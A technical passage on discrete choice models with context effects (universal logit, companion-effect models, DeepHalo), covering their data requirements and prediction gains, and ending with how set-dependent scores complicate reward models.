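One reply, which Steenburgh also gives, is that the fixed proportions need not hold for a whole market. Suppose salespeople care more about weight and scientists more about speed. When B becomes lighter, it gains 20 salespeople, 14 of them from A, and 10 scientists, 3 of them from A, so 57 percent of the new buyers come from A. When B becomes faster, it gains 10 salespeople, 7 of them from A, and 20 scientists, 6 of them from A, so only 43 percent come from A. Because tastes differ, the share drawn from A depends on which feature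 improves, as expected, even though each group still switches in fixed proportions.

This works well for a shop that shows everyone the same page, but less well for a service that predicts what each user will do. Steenburgh suggests letting the correlation between two items rise as their features become more similar, or letting each item's score depend on the features of its competitors. The second approach is very flexible, but the choices it predicts may not be consistent with any random utility model.

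### Scores that change with the companions

The most general model of this kind is McFadden's universal logit, which replaces v_a in the logit formula with a score u_a(S) that can be different in every set:

P(a|S) = exp(u_a(S)) / (sum of exp(u_b(S)) over every item b in S)

If the utility of item a in choice set S, u_a(S), can vary freely from set to set, a logit model can reproduce any choice probabilities above zero, because u_a(S) can equal the logarithm of P(a|S). The same freedom means that the model predicts nothing about sets with no observed choices. For 20 items, it has more than 9 million free parameters.

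A more practical approach is to break the score into parts:

u_a(S) = v_a + sum of v_a(b) over each companion b + sum of v_a(b, c) over each pair of companions b and c + …

Item a's base value, v_a, is the same in every set. The term v_a(b) is the change in a's score when b is present, and v_a(b, c) is a further change when b and c are both present. The series continues up to a term for the joint effect of all the other items in the set.

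The context-dependent utility model in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* extends the logit model, keeping only the base values and the effects of single companions. It has n(n − 1) − 1 free numbers for n items, or 379 for 20 items. A smaller version gives each item two lists of r numbers, one for how it affects others and one for how others affect it. To get the effect of one item on another, multiply each number in the first item's first list by the matching number in the other item's second list, then add the results. With r = 2, 20 items need 80 numbers.

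#### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Zhang and colleagues associate each of the main context effects with a term in the sum:

| Effect | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | v_a(b) below 0 | A similar item b lowers a's score |
| Attraction | v_a(d) above 0 | A decoy d raises the target's score |
| Compromise | v_a(b, c) above 0 | Two extremes b and c together raise the middle item's score |

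For the buses, suppose all the base values are 0 and each bus lowers the other's score by 0.69, the logarithm of 2. Any two of the three options tie when only those two are on offer. When all three are on offer, exp(u) is 0.5 for each bus and 1 for the car, so each bus has a 25 percent share and the car has 50 percent.

The model reproduces the odds between the two cars in Simonson's experiment if each decoy raises the score of the car it is inferior to, relative to the other car's score. The required increase is 1.08 for the smoother car and 0.75 for the economical car.

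Only relative effects like these can be estimated. The choices would be the same if the first decoy left the smoother car's score unchanged and lowered the economical car's by 1.08, so the signs in the table are partly a convention.

The compromise effect also doesn't always require a term for two companions, because with three items in total, the effects of single companions can fit any choice probabilities. Suppose people split evenly between any two of a small, a medium and a large calculator, but half choose the medium one when they see all three. These are the same shares as for the two buses and the car, so the same numbers fit, with the small and large calculators lowering each other's scores. The data alone can't show whether people like the middle option or treat the two extremes as substitutes.

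A fourth calculator could help separate these explanations. If the small and large calculators lower each other's scores, the fourth should also do better when it appears with both. If only the medium one benefits, the model needs a term for the two extremes together.

#### What data these models need

*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* proves that choices from sets that are all the same size cannot identify how much each item in a set changes the value of another. Choices from all the pairs and all the sets of three are enough when there are more than three items. For 20 items, that means 1,330 sets.

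In one of the paper's examples, the only data are choices from a set of three items, where people choose a, b and c with probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent. The logit model then predicts that they would choose a over b 89 percent of the time when offered just those two. The context-dependent model is compatible with any figure, including 11 percent. A developer can still get a prediction from this model by adding a penalty for large context effects, but that prediction partly reflects the penalty.

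A model based on particular items also can't make predictions about a new item. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) instead estimates how the features of the set change people's preferences for the features of an item. Such a model can make predictions about items that weren't in its training data.

DeepHalo also uses features, but with a neural network. The network turns each item's features into a list of numbers and averages over the set to produce a summary. It then uses the summary to adjust each item's numbers in a way that depends on that item's own features. In the basic version, one layer of these adjustments covers the effects of single companions, two layers add the effects of pairs, and so on, so the developer can limit the complexity of the effects by choosing the number of layers. The order of the items on the page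 doesn't affect the result.

### Gains in prediction

Zhang and colleagues compared the models on choices that they had kept out of training. The table converts their results into the typical probability that a model gave to the option the person actually chose:

| Data | Logit | Effects of single companions | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Shopping trips in the San Francisco area | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
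| Commutes in the San Francisco area | 38.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

Most of the improvement on the travel data comes from the effects of single companions. In a separate comparison on the shopping trips, DeepHalo fitted the training data almost as well when limited to effects of at most two companions. The hotel test had only 465 bookings, so its small differences could be due to chance.

Some of DeepHalo's gains over logit on other data have little to do with companions. On 81,086 trips in London, the figure was 42.1 percent for logit and 52.6 percent for DeepHalo, but RUMnet, a neural network version of a random utility model, reached 50.5 percent without any companion effects. On 275,609 hotel searches from Expedia, with up to 38 hotels each, the figure was 7.2 percent for logit, 8.0 percent for DeepHalo and 7.6 percent for RUMnet. A developer who compared DeepHalo only with logit would overestimate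 how much context matters.

Even the remaining gains don't prove that the other available options affected how much people valued each one, because the options in the travel data depended on the traveler. For example, a household without a car can't drive to work. A flexible model can predict choices better by using the list of options as a clue about the household, but still wrongly predict what would happen if a city added a bus line.

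### The costs of flexibility

| Model | Free numbers for n items | With 20 items | Data that identify it | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | n − 1 | 19 | Pairs | Any change in the odds |
| Nested logit, L at most 1 | up to 2n − 3 | 37 | Sets with and without similar items | Overlapping groups, attraction |
| Mixed logit with two types | 2n − 1 | 39 | Sets of different sizes | More than two types, attraction |
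| Correlated probit | n(n + 1)/2 − 2 | 208 | Rankings of three | Attraction |
| Effects of single companions | n(n − 1) − 1 | 379 | Sets of two sizes | Effects that need two particular companions |
| Universal logit | (n − 2) × 2^(n−1) + 1 | 9,437,185 | Every set | Nothing |

A model with too many free parameters can predict worse than a simpler one. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* includes a test in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. The test used 120 photographs and collected 3,355 answers, but the full model has 14,279 free parameters. It still predicted new answers better than logit and mixed logit, probably because the choice depends so heavily on the other photographs shown. The smaller versions, which use short lists of numbers, predicted considerably better than the full model.

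Finding the best set also becomes harder. With companion effects, replacing one item changes the scores of the others, so a program has to evaluate whole sets instead of sorting the items. Checking every set is feasible when choosing ten items from 20, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten from 100. Filling the slots one at a time is much faster, but it can miss combinations such as the printer and its ink.

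Set-dependent values pose a further problem for reward models, because reinforcement learning needs one number to maximize. Random utility models still provide one. If a chatbot shows a single response, training can maximize that response's average utility. Correlations between responses' utilities then matter only because ignoring them can distort the estimated averages.

In a model with companion effects, choices can't determine the base value v_a, which might otherwise serve as the score for a response that appears alone. Suppose a developer adds 1 to the base value of response a and to a's effect on every possible companion. In any set that contains a, all the scores rise by 1, so no choice probability changes. The developer could instead score each response by how often people choose it over a fixed reference response, but the ranking can depend on the reference.
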